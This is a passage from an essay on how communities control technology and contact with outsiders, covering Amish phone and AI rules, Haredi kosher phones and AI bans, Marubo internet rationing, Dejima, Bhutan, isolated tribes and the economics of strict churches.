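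People who lose an argument over the Ordnung may give way, move to a settlement with rules they prefer, or take part in a split. In 1895 an Amish church at Grantsville, Maryland, split partly over telephones. The more permissive side, which had lost the argument, became part of what is now the Conservative Mennonite Conference. Its members no longer decide such things as a group, so they can buy a cell phone without asking the congregation.

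Splits also make the method look more successful than it is. If the people who want cars leave, those who remain will seem united in keeping buggies. A fair test would follow everyone who belonged to the church before the argument, including those who left for another church.

### A minister with a smartphone

Ems spent three years among the Amish, mostly in Indiana, and interviewed about 30 people she calls thought leaders. She found three informal ways in which they control technology alongside the formal rules:

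- Bishops, ministers and deacons teach members the proper use of a device. A businessman named Sam told her that young people in particular need to learn "the why".
- People handle a new device by analogy with an older arrangement, as when builders treated the cell phone as a kind of business landline.
- Using a device properly becomes a sign of belonging to the group.

One of her closest contacts was Noah, a 57-year-old entrepreneur and minister who had a smartphone, email and a Facebook account. He said that how someone uses a technology matters more than whether they use it. He tried to set an example, asked others to hold him accountable and admitted his mistakes.

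The Amish don't claim to reject modern technology as such, so it is unfair to call people like Noah hypocrites. Ethics Alarms (2026), a commentary blog, makes a similar charge against the Amish in general, calling them "a cult without integrity regarding technology". The charge is stronger against the members whose cell phones broke their own churches' rules, though Ems counts this as freedom to adapt and denies that they were exploiting loopholes.

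Her account has its own weakness, since almost any broken rule could count as flexibility. She also relied heavily on leaders, who have reason to describe their communities as thoughtful. A teenager or an unhappy spouse might have told her something else. It would help to know whether the church knows about the phone and whether anyone ever has to give one up. Noah was apparently open about his. The districts that traded cell phones for cordless ones made people give something up, so flexibility seems the better description there, whereas a builder who hides a smartphone from his bishop is just breaking the rule.

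### Calling ChatGPT from a flip phone

Holmes County, Ohio, has the highest concentration of Amish people of any American county. Erik German's *Why the Amish Are Falling in Love With AI* (2026), in New York Magazine, describes Daniel Wengerd, an Old Order minister there who used ChatGPT to help write a Valentine's note to his wife, who noticed that it didn't sound like him. Wengerd had taken part in his congregation's decisions to ban smartphones and social media and to allow e-bikes, flip phones, solar power and internet access with religious filtering.

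His relative Lewis Wengerd, 21, works for a concrete contractor and needed to research an excavating machine. He had no computer nearby and his church bans smartphones, so he called 1-800-CHATGPT from his flip phone. Other Amish users use ChatGPT to improve client emails, review contracts or track production, according to Amish America's *1-800-CHATGPT*, which discusses German's article.

Few Amish have tried generative AI so far. Marcus Yoder of the Amish and Mennonite Heritage Center estimates that fewer than half of the Amish in Holmes County have internet access and that fewer than 10% of those have tried generative AI. That is less than 5% of a settlement of about 40,000, or fewer than 2,000 people. This is one informed man's guess, and it may leave out people who have no internet and only call the number. An Amish woman who commented on the Amish America page had never heard of it.

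Older rules about smartphones and the internet probably explain the low figure more than any decision about AI does. Those rules will slow AI's adoption only as long as people need a screen to use it. Lewis Wengerd's church had allowed a phone that makes calls, which was then a reasonable way to keep the internet out. After OpenAI opened the telephone line in December 2024, the same phone could reach a chatbot without modification.

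### Rulings from the rabbis

Ultra-Orthodox (Haredi) leaders noticed the same gap in their own rules and tried to close it with top-down rulings. Many Haredim belong to Hasidic dynasties, each led by a rebbe who has great authority over his followers. Others look to the heads of leading yeshivas, or religious academies. No central body governs all of them, as Byron (2026) points out in *The Jewish Case Against AI*, so a ruling binds only those who accept the rabbis behind it.

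Haredi communities began ruling on AI soon after ChatGPT appeared in 2022. The Skver dynasty banned it as a "window into heresy", according to NEWSru.co.il's Russian-language report on the debate among American Hasidim, *В хасидских общинах США ведется дискуссия о допустимости использования ИИ* (2026). In June 2023, 25 Haredi rabbis signed a public ban on chatbots, according to the Jewish journal Sapir.

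On 4 January 2026, the elders of four Hasidic dynasties and more than a dozen yeshivas met in Lakewood, New Jersey. They called for a day of prayer and fasting, and for phones and phone lines that block AI services, according to Lakewood Alerts' *Gedolei Yisroel Convene in Lakewood for Emergency Gathering to Address AI Dangers*. They worried that people used to an agreeable chatbot would cope badly with friction at home. They also objected to AI in religious study, where the effort is part of the purpose. One leader told Keene, in *These rabbis are making a case against AI. Will anyone listen?*, that he wants people to open the book and find their own question and answer. Their concerns resemble those of the Amish, though the rabbis reached them without a vote or a trial period.

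The rabbis of the Gur dynasty set more detailed rules. In a letter reported in Israel National News' *Gur Hasidim prohibit use of artificial intelligence* (2026), they forbade any "dialogue" with AI, including conversations for work and even automated customer service. Followers may use some tools that only produce an output, such as an image, under the supervision of a Gur office. In May, Aaron Teitelbaum, who leads one of the two branches of Satmar, went further in a live broadcast to all the branch's institutions. He said families could keep computers and smartphones out of the home, but this time "there is no such solution". He told anyone who knew of a person with a connection to AI to report it to their school or institution, according to Israel National News.

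Other leaders are more relaxed. The Karlin-Stolin rebbe has compared using a smartphone to driving a car, a risk to accept for work or essential matters, according to VINnews' *‘Like Driving a Car’* (2025). In 2025, Chabad representatives proposed a chatbot based on rabbinic literature.

The bans don't seem to have stopped many people from using AI. In an informal 2025 survey by Ruth Tsuria of Seton Hall University, reported by NEWSru.co.il, 94% of ultra-Orthodox respondents in the United States used AI at least once a week, and two thirds asked it about Jewish law. People who answer such a survey are probably keener on AI than their neighbours, so the true share may be much lower. But interviews in Israel also suggest widespread use. David, a man from a very conservative community, says in *The Haredim's New, Liberal Friend* (Spiriton, 2026) that "everyone" there consults ChatGPT. Rabbi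 Binyamin Chuta, who strongly opposes AI, said that two of his own daughters use it at work.

In 2012, about 40,000 Haredi men filled a New York baseball stadium to hear rabbis condemn the internet. The anthropologist Ayala Fader told Keene that the leaders had originally wanted a total ban but soon settled for filtering. Online business has since become central to the Haredi economy, which makes a ban on AI at work even harder to keep.

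A rabbinic ruling can reach followers in several countries within a day, but the rebbe who issued it may not learn whether they will accept it until people have begun to ignore it. The Amish process takes years, though by the end the district's leaders know which rules members will accept.

### Where group review is weak

Business pressure distorts an Amish trial of a new tool from the start, because the first person to try it is often a business owner who expects to profit and sees the benefits long before his family or neighbours notice any drawbacks. Amish business owners argued harder for cell phones during and after the 2009 recession, as competition over customer service increased. In *Amish Workarounds*, owners in northern Indiana told Ems that they struggled to stay competitive without giving up their values. Not all owners want looser rules. The most worried speaker in Nolt's essay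 is a businessman who gave up the cell phone he had used for work. But if enough competitors adopt a tool, a member who refuses it may lose the business, which leaves the district little freedom to reject the tool.

Members also have unequal influence, despite their equal votes. The bishop largely decides what comes before the meeting, so he can delay a change that members want, or let one spread by never raising it. Women vote but can't become ministers, although Nolt has heard of cases in which their opinions decided the outcome. Unbaptised young people, some of whom have easier access to smartphones than their parents do, have no vote. Amish teaching also prizes *Gelassenheit*, or yielding to God, the church and its elders. Someone brought up to give way may agree to a rule she dislikes, so a district that looks "at peace" may contain more disagreement than its leaders realise.

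The speed at which a technology arrives is probably the hardest of these problems to fix. The telephone reached rural Lancaster County along visible wires, and the Amish had about a decade to judge it. 1-800-CHATGPT became available to every district in the country at once, so no district could wait to see how it affected a neighbouring one. A district could still compare itself with neighbours that had banned such calls, if it knew who was calling.

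A phone call to a chatbot looks like any other phone call, so others may not notice it. The businessman in Nolt's essay raised the same problem with smartphones in 2014. He argued that individuals can't make consistently good choices alone, and that a private device hides their choices from the people who could help. Teitelbaum's demand that people report AI users is one response. Reporting might help a leader learn who is using AI, but it would also make users less willing to have the conversations that Amish review depends on.

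## Limiting contact: altered devices, go-betweens and closed borders

A church that can't monitor how its members use their phones can try altering the devices. Ems learned of one example from Joe, an Amish business owner. About 100 construction crews left his settlement every day and needed to make calls from the road, but several ministers wanted members to give up the cell phones that many already had. The compromise was the "black-box phone", an ordinary landline telephone with an attachment that connects it to the cellular network. It draws power from a vehicle's cigarette lighter, and Joe carried his prototype in a plywood box. The whole crew shares the phone and can overhear every call, and it can't send texts or go online.

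In *selective contact*, a community accepts some outside goods, tools or people and refuses others under its own rules. Some communities alter devices, while others turn away almost every visitor.

| Method | What gets in | What stays out | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altered device | Calls, accounts, written orders | Private messages, most of the web | Ministers or rabbis, and whoever makes or approves the device |
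| Go-between | Car journeys, online sales | Ownership and constant access | Fellow members, who can see who owns what |
| Fixed hours | The whole internet for part of the day | The internet during work and sleep | Village leaders |
| Controlled border | Chosen goods, books and visitors | Most foreigners and their influence | The community's own government |
| No contact | Almost nothing | People, goods and their diseases | Usually a much stronger outside state |

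### Devices with features removed

The ministers in Joe's settlement hoped that the black-box phone would make individual cell phones unnecessary. That could work for a builder who only wants to call customers, but one who also wants to text his friends can still carry a second phone.

Allen Hoover's Classic, a stripped-down computer sold to Plain businesses, leaves less room for private choices. He told The Philadelphia Inquirer that his children would find uses for a normal computer that he knew nothing about, and that 50 home computers would be 50 different systems. He therefore made every unit alike, so a church has to judge only one machine. The Classic runs free office, accounting and design software on Linux, and he sells about 400 a year. He has made it faster over time but refuses to let buyers add programs, which he thinks is why it is about the only such computer still being sold.

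But Hoover set the limits himself. He consulted interested businesspeople before designing the machine but "never asked the church for permission", which he now calls probably a mistake. His limits also applied only to people who kept buying from him, and many communities didn't.

The furniture maker Daniel answers email by fax through a service called PcFreeMail, which is slower than using a computer or a phone. Ems thinks the inconvenience is part of the purpose, because Daniel gets his orders without having the web in his workshop. He found the service in The Plain Communities Business Exchange, a monthly paper whose advertisements mostly fit Amish rules.

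Scholars disagree about how long such arrangements can last. In 2017 the psychologist Charles Jantzi asked whether the internet threatens Amish life in a way that earlier electronics didn't, and he was inclined to think social media would undermine its central values. Anabaptist World's *Tech-savvy Amish* places Ems at the hopeful end of this debate. The Classic's history partly supports Jantzi's view, since the strict version survived but many of its first users ended up online.

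### Kosher phones and who controls them

Ultra-Orthodox leaders in Israel restrict phone lines as well as devices. They first banned the internet outright, then let individuals use it for work, and later approved filtered services, according to *Haredi Society and the Internet*, a 2022 analysis from INSS, an Israeli security institute. A standard "kosher" phone has no texting, video, radio, camera or internet. People who need it to earn a living can use a different kind of device that allows email, WhatsApp and approved websites. The Rabbinical Committee for Communications oversees the kosher lines and decides which numbers they can't call.

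Kosher numbers start with recognisable digits, so a school that asks for a parent's number learns what sort of phone the parent has. People with other numbers can't get their children into Haredi schools, and their marriage prospects suffer, according to JPPI's *High Court Snuffs Out Hope for Tech-Savvy Haredim*. That is an opinion piece by an opponent of the system. But Ashuri, Shacham and Vidmann (2025), in *Do mobile phone numbers have politics?*, also describe leaders using numbers to identify members with unauthorised phones. They studied 1,905 posts on an ultra-Orthodox forum and found that people there saw the numbers as instruments of economic, political and cultural power. (People who post on an internet forum may resent the system more than most.)

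INSS considers the restrictions effective. In an official 2020 survey, 61% of Haredim used the internet, but 70% had no cell phone with internet access and 85% stayed off social networks. A research company found that filters covered about 78% of home connections. However, the share using mobile internet doubled from 15% to 30% after two leading rabbis in 2014 permitted a filtered version for work. INSS reasonably counts those users as obedient, but the rabbis had also greatly relaxed their original ban.

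Many Haredim apparently carry two phones. In August 2026 the president of Israel's Supreme Court, Isaac Amit, said that a "very significant percentage" of Haredim had a kosher phone "to show off" and a smarter one for real use. *‘Brazen mockery’* (Israel National News, 2026) reports that the Haredi party Shas called his remark mockery. Amit was repeating what he had heard, but older figures partly support him. JPPI says that 84% of Haredi adults used kosher phones. If that is right and 30% had mobile internet, at least 14% had both (84 + 30 − 100). Some of those second phones would have been the filtered kind that rabbis allow, so the overlap doesn't show how many people were hiding one.

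The system also gives the committee power over the people the system is meant to protect. The Jerusalem Post reported that in July 2021 the communications minister, Yoaz Hendel, banned the committee from blocking welfare services and state institutions, and required mobile companies to publish the blocked numbers. He then decided to let adults keep their kosher number when they moved to a smartphone, according to The Times of Israel's *Despite Haredi ire, minister OKs full number mobility on kosher phone lines*. Haredi leaders called the plan a worse threat than the Holocaust. Under it, schools would no longer have been able to tell from a parent's number whether the parent used a kosher phone.

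The High Court suspended the change in 2022, and Hendel's successor, Shlomo Karhi, announced that he would cancel it. Both ministers' supporters said they were defending free choice. For Karhi this meant not interfering with the phones people had signed up for, while JPPI thought people weren't choosing freely if having a different number could keep their children out of a school. In July 2024 parliament sided with the committee by requiring anyone who switches to a non-kosher phone to give up their number. About 600,000 people had kosher lines by then, according to The Jerusalem Post. Officials at the finance ministry and the competition authority warned that a monopoly would raise prices.

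Some Haredim also object to the people in charge. When Karhi took office, Israel National News reported that the Gur dynasty ran the existing platform and that two other Haredi parties wanted competitors to it. Rabbi Edelstein, a leading rabbi outside the Hasidic dynasties, set up a rival body because he thought the committee was neglecting some communities, according to ch10.co.il's *Rabbi Edelstein established an alternative body*.

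Their complaint looks reasonable after what happened in 2026. Army Radio reported that the filter on kosher lines, which was meant to keep out pornography, also blocked tens of thousands of other numbers, including a suicide prevention hotline and the Child Welfare Council, and that this affected about half a million Haredim. According to The Jerusalem Post, the carrier Rami Levy Communications told the station that the committee chose the numbers "at its discretion" under agreements that subscribers had signed.

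Kosher phones also depend on outsiders. When Israel prepared to close its 2G and 3G networks, at least 150,000 Haredim had phones that were about to stop working, a telecom executive told The Yeshiva World (*WILL KOSHER PHONES GO DARK?*). Haredim had feared that nobody could make a suitable phone for the newer networks, but this proved unfounded, according to Ynet's *2G, 3G cellular networks to shut down*. The committee was able to help bring in dozens of newer models, many from India and China, because manufacturers abroad still made basic handsets.

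The Israeli state increasingly adjusts its services to kosher phones. A law passed in July 2026 requires public bodies to send voice messages to these phones as an alternative to digital notices, so that owners don't miss deadlines, Israel National News' Hebrew site reported. In November Clalit, the country's largest health fund, said it was developing a conversational phone system to help kosher phone users sort symptoms and book appointments, according to The Yeshiva World's *NO SMARTPHONE NEEDED*. The system would make it easier to live without a smartphone, but it might conflict with the Gur rabbis' ban on talking to automated customer service.

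### Using a thing without owning it

Go-betweens let a community use a technology that someone else keeps. Ems interviewed Amish business owners in northern Indiana and found two kinds of workaround. One is to limit how people use a device, and the other is to use it through a trusted non-Amish person. The oldest example of using a go-between is riding in other people's cars.

Owning a car makes each extra trip cheap. Suppose a family pays $6,000 a year to keep a car, before fuel, and fuel for a ten-mile trip costs $2. Once the family has paid the $6,000, it has little reason to stay at home. A hired driver who charges $1.50 a mile costs $15 for the same trip, and the family has to phone ahead and perhaps share the van. It will still go to the hospital, but may skip the shopping centre. The rule against ownership is also easy to enforce, because everyone can see a car parked in the yard,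 whereas neighbours would find it hard to count unnecessary journeys.

Hiring rides also makes it easier to stop using cars than owning one does. After ten years of owning a car, a family may have arranged its work and friendships around driving, which makes the car hard to give up. The same can happen, more slowly, to someone who takes a hired van to a distant factory every day.

For online sales, the go-between may be a shop or a member of a less strict church. At Snyder's, a furniture store, a Mennonite office manager named Andrea Groff updated the website. In *Plain People get online* (Parmley, 2015), she said that Amish and Mennonite businesses had become more willing to sell online over the previous five to seven years. Her cousin said that customers had got used to free shipping from Amazon, which the store couldn't offer. A workshop that never goes online can therefore still face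 pressure from Amazon through the store that sells its furniture.

A go-between can gain leverage. A driver has little, at least where plenty of neighbours own vans. A website that brings in most of a workshop's orders has much more, because it holds the customers' names, the reviews and the web address. If its owner demands a bigger commission or faster delivery, the workshop may have to agree or start again with no customers. Selling through two stores and keeping a paper list of past buyers would help. But neither would stop a businessman from using an assistant who is online all day to get most of what his church wanted him to do without.

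### Starlink by the hour

The Marubo are about 2,000 people in villages along the Ituí River in western Brazil. In 2023 they got satellite internet from SpaceX's Starlink service, through antennas that an American donor had paid for. Jack Nicas reported in The New York Times in June 2024 that villagers could now call for help after a snakebite and talk to relatives in distant cities. But some complained that teenagers were always on their phones and that people were neglecting the hunting and planting that fed them.

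The leaders responded by limiting the internet to two hours each morning, five hours each evening and all day on Sunday, or at most 66 of the 168 hours in a week. Rationing protects time for work and sleep, and it is simple to enforce when a village shares one antenna. But it doesn't control what people look at during the permitted hours, and they can download videos to watch after the internet is switched off.

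Other news outlets then distorted the story. Nicas had mentioned a leader's complaint that young men were sharing explicit videos in group chats, and a TMZ headline called the tribe addicted to pornography. According to The Independent, the Times published a second article saying that the Marubo were not addicted and that the paper had never suggested they were.

The tribe filed a defamation lawsuit in Los Angeles against the Times and other outlets. The plaintiffs claimed that Nicas had spent less than 48 hours in the village, while he wrote that he had spent a week with the Marubo. Both could be true if he spent the rest of the week elsewhere among them. MyNewsLA (2025) reported that the plaintiffs dropped Yahoo, which had republished the story, from the case without giving a reason, and that a judge dismissed all the claims against the Times in September 2025. She ruled under a California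 law that lets courts throw out weak lawsuits over speech on public matters, so she didn't have to decide how the internet had affected the Marubo.

There is no good evidence for the addiction story. The evidence that rationing worked is also weak, since nobody seems to have measured hunting, schoolwork or sleep before and after the leaders set the hours. The case does show that a small community can spot a problem within months and agree on a limit, which is faster than the Amish usually are.

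### Japan's one Dutch island

Japan's Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers from 1603, feared that Christian missionaries and their converts would help foreign powers gain influence in the country. In the 1630s they banned Japanese people from travelling abroad, on pain of death, and expelled the Portuguese. From 1641 the only Europeans who could trade with Japan were the Dutch, who had to live on Dejima, a small artificial island at Nagasaki with a guarded bridge to the town.

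Japan was never completely closed. Chinese merchants also traded at Nagasaki, usually on a larger scale than the Dutch, and three Japanese domains handled trade with Korea, the Ryukyu Islands and the Ainu people of the north. Ronald Toby argued in *State and Diplomacy in Early Modern Japan* (1984) that the shoguns managed foreign relations to strengthen their own authority and did not want to end them.

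Dutch ships brought silk, cloth, sugar and medicines, and left with silver and later copper. The Dutch East India Company made large profits in the early decades, as did Nagasaki's merchants and officials. The shogunate eventually took a share through an official clearing house. When the government worried about losing too much metal, it cut the number of ships, and from 1715 it allowed the Dutch only two a year. Smugglers evaded some of these limits, mainly by meeting Chinese ships at sea.

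The Dutch also had to deliver a yearly report on world events. In 1720 the shogun Yoshimune relaxed the ban on foreign books that had nothing to do with Christianity, and in 1774 a group of Japanese doctors published a translation of a European anatomy text. Japan gained a good deal of European knowledge this way without admitting many Europeans.

The system lasted for two centuries partly because no stronger power tried hard to end it. In 1808 the British frigate Phaeton sailed into Nagasaki under a Dutch flag. Its crew seized two Dutchmen and demanded supplies, which they got because the garrison was too weak to resist. The Dutch warned Japan in 1852 that an American fleet was coming. Commodore Matthew Perry arrived with four warships in July 1853, returned with a larger force in February 1854, and within weeks had a treaty that opened two ports to American ships. A second treaty in 1858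 limited Japan's control of its tariffs and exempted Americans in Japan from its courts, and the shogunate fell ten years later.

Dejima had given the shoguns good information but no navy, and for most of the period their own laws had banned building large ocean-going ships. Still, Japan stayed independent and industrialised quickly, and the scholars who had studied Dutch books were among the first able to help. Dejima failed to keep foreigners out forever, but it worked rather well until 1853 as a way to choose what to learn from them.

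### Bhutan's late television and expensive visas

Bhutan, a Himalayan kingdom of under 800,000 people between India and China, did not allow television until 1999. The ban had been only partly effective for years, since people rented videos and some had illegal satellite dishes. The government began with a national channel in English and Dzongkha, the national language, but cable companies were soon selling dozens of foreign ones. Officials later removed a few, including one that showed wrestling.

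In 2003 the Guardian blamed television for a crime wave in Bhutan. The country was also getting new roads, bigger towns and more paid work, so a rise in crime after 1999 is weak evidence against television in particular. Delaying television let the government see what had happened elsewhere and prepare some programmes of its own. It apparently gave much less thought to how a small national channel would compete with India's entertainment industry.

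Bhutan has used prices to limit tourism since it first admitted paying tourists in 1974. For many years most foreigners had to buy a package that included a guide and hotel, which in later years cost $250 a day in high season. In 2022 the government replaced the package requirement with a fee of $200 a night on top of all other costs, then halved the fee the next year to attract more visitors. A fee is easier to adjust than a ban, and it brings in money that the government can spend on schools and health care.

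But Indians did not have to pay, and in 2019 about three quarters of Bhutan's roughly 316,000 visitors came from India and other exempt neighbours. Bhutan now charges Indians 1,200 rupees a night, about an eighth of what other foreigners pay. India buys Bhutan's hydropower and supplies most of its imports, so Bhutan can't easily treat Indian tourists like everyone else.

### Peoples who live without contact

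Survival International, which campaigns for the rights of tribal peoples, counted 196 isolated Indigenous groups in 2025, most of them in the Amazon. Brazil's Indigenous affairs agency, FUNAI, used to leave machetes and pots in the forest to draw such groups out. Its field agents then saw many of the people they contacted die. The Panará of central Brazil numbered several hundred when they met a government team in 1973, and two years later disease had reduced them to 79.

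In 1987 FUNAI reversed its policy, with strong support from the field agent Sydney Possuelo. Its staff now look for abandoned camps and other signs of where a group lives, then try to keep loggers, miners and missionaries away. They make contact only if the group seeks it or faces disaster.

*Mortality from contact-related epidemics among indigenous populations in Greater Amazonia* (Walker, Sattenspiel and Hill, 2015) compiles records of 117 epidemics in 59 societies between 1875 and 2008. These epidemics killed more than 11,000 people, mostly through measles, influenza and malaria. Death rates fell over the period and, independently, with the time since a group's first peaceful contact. The first years after contact are therefore the most dangerous, though less so than a century ago. The records may miss both the worst and the mildest outbreaks, because a group that died out completely may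 have left none and people had little reason to record an outbreak that killed nobody.

In *Protecting isolated tribes*, a 2015 editorial in *Science*, the anthropologists Robert Walker and Kim Hill made the controversial argument that governments should plan contact with isolated groups, using interpreters and doctors who would stay long after the first meeting. They thought that most of these groups were too small to survive alone and that outsiders would reach them anyway, without doctors. They also doubted that isolation was an informed choice. Hill had interviewed people who came out of the forest, and many said they had stayed hidden because they feared being killed.

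Survival International's director, Stephen Corry, called the proposal dangerous. He said that isolated peoples do well where governments protect their land, and that officials who want the timber or oil would welcome an excuse for contact. Other opponents stressed that groups who shoot arrows at visitors or block paths with spears have made their wishes clear. If contact turns out to be a mistake, the government also can't restore the group's isolation.

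Hill's interviews weaken the idea that isolation is freely chosen. But removing outsiders, as Survival International wants, would help people who hide because those outsiders might kill them. The practical disagreement is about what a government can be trusted to do. A medical team for one village costs less than guarding a forest the size of a small country, but the team would have to stay for years, and FUNAI has often lacked the money and staff for either job.

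Both sides can cite events in the Brazilian state of Acre in June 2014. A small isolated group approached a village on the Envira River and soon caught a respiratory infection. A government medical team treated them, and no deaths were reported. The group said that outsiders had attacked them and killed many of their relatives. So doctors can prevent deaths after contact, and violence on badly protected land can force people into contact they might otherwise have avoided.

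Protection can also come too late. By the 1990s, ranchers and land-grabbers had killed all but one man of a small people in the state of Rondônia. FUNAI teams found him in 1996 and tried several times to contact him, but gave up after he wounded an agent with an arrow in the mid-2000s. From then on they guarded his forest and left him alone. They found him dead in 2022, and no speakers of his language remain.

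None of these groups could keep out a modern state that was determined to come in. The Sentinelese, perhaps 50 to 200 people on North Sentinel Island in the Bay of Bengal, fire arrows at intruders, and their reefs make landing difficult. The British officer Maurice Portman still managed to carry off six of them in 1880. The two adults soon died, and he sent the four children, who may have been carrying an infection, back with presents. Indian officials began visiting in 1967, leaving coconuts and other gifts, and in 1991 some islanders took coconuts directly from the officials' hands. India ended the visits later that decade, partly because disease had followed contact with other Andaman peoples.

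Indian law now forbids outsiders to approach North Sentinel Island, but patrols enforce it imperfectly. In 2018 the American missionary John Allen Chau paid fishermen to take him there, and the Sentinelese killed him. In March 2025 another American, Mykhailo Polyakov, landed for a few minutes and left a coconut and a can of Diet Coke on the beach. Police arrested him two days later, but he could already have brought a virus ashore.

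## Keeping members: schooling, adult commitment and the cost of leaving

A community that keeps outsiders away can still die out if its children leave. Almost all new Amish members are children of Amish parents, as Amish America's *Study: Only 154 People Have Joined the Amish in Nearly a Century* shows. The usual measure of how well a group keeps its young people is its *retention rate*, the share of people raised in it who stay as adults.

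The Amish retention rate of about 85% is high for an American religious group. In a 2024 Pew survey, 70% of Americans raised Protestant were still Protestant and 56% of those raised Catholic were still Catholic, according to OrthoChristian's *Orthodox cradle retention in America stands at roughly 60%* (2026). A Baptist who becomes a Methodist presumably counts as still Protestant, so the share who stayed in their own denomination is probably lower.

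Amish families are so large that a church could lose more than half of each generation and still grow, so growth alone is weak evidence that most young people want to stay.

### From eighth grade to baptism

Amish children typically attend a one-room school with a single teacher who left school after eighth grade. The children also leave after eighth grade, aged about 14. According to *Making Sect Life Better* (Wang, 2009), the Amish were fairly content with small rural public schools until states merged them into bigger ones and enforced high school attendance, especially after the Second World War. The Amish then built their own schools. They thought high school would give children ambitions that led away from farm and family, and in 1972 the US Supreme Court exempted them from compulsory high school.

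Amish children speak Pennsylvania Dutch, a German dialect, at home. They use English in school and with outsiders, and read the Bible in High German. At about 16 they begin *Rumspringa*, or "running around", when they spend much of their free time with other Amish teenagers and away from their parents. They aren't yet church members, so the church can't discipline them for buying a phone or driving a car.

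Then they decide whether to accept baptism. Wang cites an estimate that about 60% of those who join do so before they turn 21. Someone who never joins will see less of their family and get less help from them. But someone who joins and later leaves faces excommunication and shunning, which often cut them off completely, according to *Key Decisions in the Lives of the Old Order Amish* (Greksa and Korbin, 2002). Only a few people leave after baptism, according to the Young Center's *Population Growth*.

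A member's *exit cost* is what they lose by leaving, such as family ties, income or usable skills. For the Amish it rises sharply at baptism, which gives anyone unsure a good reason to leave before then. But part of it builds up much earlier, because a boy who leaves school at 14 will find it harder to become an engineer at 20, whether or not he is baptized.

### Why a costly rule can leave everyone better off

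Strict churches ask people to give up things that seem harmless, and many of these churches thrive. In *Sacrifice and Stigma*, the economist Iannaccone (1992) offered an explanation that doesn't assume members have a special taste for sacrifice. He treated a religion as a club whose members produce something together, such as good singing or help after a fire. Each member benefits from the others' effort, so each is tempted to contribute little.

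Suppose a group has ten members, and each has one hour to spend. An hour spent on the group produces 3 units of benefit, which all ten share equally. An hour spent outside is worth 1 unit to the person who spends it. A member would get back only 0.3 units from an hour she gave to the group, so she spends it outside. Everyone else reasons the same way, so each member ends up with 1 unit, when each would have had 3 if they had all contributed.

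Now the group bans something that makes outside hours enjoyable or profitable, such as cars or high school diplomas, and the value of an outside hour falls to 0.2. Each member now does better by contributing, because a contributed hour returns 0.3 to the person who gives it. All ten contribute and each receives 3, which is three times what they had before the ban, even though the ban itself produces nothing and makes outside life worse.

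More generally, if an hour of group work produces *b*, the group has *n* members and an outside hour is worth *w*, a self-interested member contributes only when

b / n > w

A ban works by lowering *w*. It becomes less effective as the group grows, at least if an hour's work produces the same total benefit however many members share it. With fifteen members, each would get back exactly 0.2, and with more than fifteen, this ban would no longer be strict enough. Amish districts split when they get too big, mainly because members worship in one another's houses, but splitting may also reduce free riding.

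The ban also keeps out people who would take more than they give. Suppose one of the ten is an engineer whose outside hour is worth 5, and the other nine contribute regardless of what he does. Without a ban, he can keep his 5 and still collect a tenth of the others' 27 units, for a total of 7.7. If the ban cuts his outside hour to a fifth of its value, as it does for everyone else, he gets 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 if he stays without contributing, 3 if he stays and contributes, and 5 if he leaves, so he leaves. The remaining nine then share their 27 units and get 3 each, up from 2.7.

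The Everyday Sociology Blog's *Strict vs. Lax Churches* (2008) quotes a later passage in which Iannaccone wrote that the choice becomes "participate fully or not at all". For an adult convert, this is much like deciding whether to join a demanding sports team. The choice is harder for someone born into the group, because the engineer in the example may have to leave his parents to get his 5.

### Students, communes and congregations

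Aimone, Iannaccone and colleagues (2010), in *Endogenous Group Formation via Unproductive Costs*, tested the idea on 120 university students who had no shared religion. Each student got ten tokens and joined a group of four. Students earned 1 for each token they kept, while each token given to the group paid all four members 0.40, or 1.60 in total. Giving a token therefore helped the group but left the giver 0.60 worse off.

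In another version, the students first chose to reduce the value of the tokens they would keep by between 5% and 45%. The experimenters then grouped students who had made similar choices. Nobody received the lost value.

Habitual free riders made up 9% of the groups that sacrificed more than the minimum, and 41% of the others. The groups that sacrificed more also gave more. In one set of sessions their members gave an average of 3.75 tokens each, compared with 1.34 in the rest. A kept token was always worth at least 0.55, so a purely selfish student would still have given nothing. The sacrifice therefore seems to have worked largely by bringing cooperative people together. But members of these groups earned only slightly more on average, and they ran a bigger risk of ending up worse off. (They could also all go home after two and a half hours.)

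In *Cooperation and Commune Longevity* (2003), Richard Sosis and Eric Bressler used historical records on 83 nineteenth-century American communes to count the sacrifices each required of its members, such as giving up alcohol, certain foods or private property. Religious communes that required more sacrifices lasted longer. Among secular communes, the number of sacrifices made no clear difference.

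The club model doesn't easily explain this, because Iannaccone's reasoning doesn't depend on belief in God. One possible reason is that people who think a rule is sacred don't keep asking whether it is worth the trouble, while members of a socialist commune could reopen the question at every meeting. Long-lived communes may also have had more time to add rules and left more records of them.

The evidence from ordinary churches is weaker still. Tamney (2005), in *Does Strictness Explain the Appeal of Working-Class Conservative Protestant Congregations?*, concluded that published case studies did not support the theory that strictness makes congregations grow, although most of those studies concerned middle-class churches. A suburban church that discourages drinking demands much less of its members than a church that bans cars, so strictness may matter only when it changes most of a person's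 week.

### Who leaves the Amish

The best evidence on Amish retention comes from directories in which families list their children. Greksa and Korbin used the 1993 directory for the Geauga settlement in north-eastern Ohio, which covered 3,768 adult children from 674 families. They counted the share in each ten-year birth group who were no longer Amish:

| Born | Men who left | Women who left |
|---|---|---|
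| 1928–37 | 32.6% | 30.3% |
| 1938–47 | 16.5% | 18.3% |
| 1948–57 | 13.1% | 9.0% |
| 1958–67 | 4.9% | 4.9% |

During part of this period, the Amish of Geauga were giving up farming, which many people considered the foundation of Amish life. The share of male household heads who farmed fell from 31% in 1973 to 17% in 1993. More men took jobs in factories and construction, and many of the factory workers had non-Amish colleagues. If meeting outsiders and earning wages drew people away from the community, more people should have left.

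The directory doesn't distinguish people who left before baptism from those who left after it. About 29% of the people counted as having left were missing, with no status given, and some of them may have been Amish in another settlement. The youngest group was only 25 to 35 years old, so a few more may have left later, and the oldest group had just 181 people. Still, a fall from around 30% to 5% is too big for these problems to explain easily. Greksa and Korbin cite a similar fall, from about 18% to 5%, in the Elkhart-LaGrange settlement in Indiana.

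In Geauga, families of factory, lumber and construction workers were slightly less likely than farming families to have a child leave the church. About 15% of farming families had at least one child who had left, compared with 23% of other families, but the difference came from fathers with unusual or unclear occupations, 42% of whom had lost a child from the church. Leaving also ran in families. When the eldest child left, at least one younger child also left in 60% of families, compared with 15% when the eldest stayed.

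*The Cultivation of the Soil as a Moral Directive* (Ericksen, Ericksen and Hostetler, 1980) used a large family history to trace 2,138 people born to Amish parents in Lancaster County, Pennsylvania, before 1940. It found that 22% had left the Amish, and the share was slightly higher among those born after 1920. In families interviewed in 1976, only 2% of the grown children of working farmers had left, compared with 13% of the children of other men.

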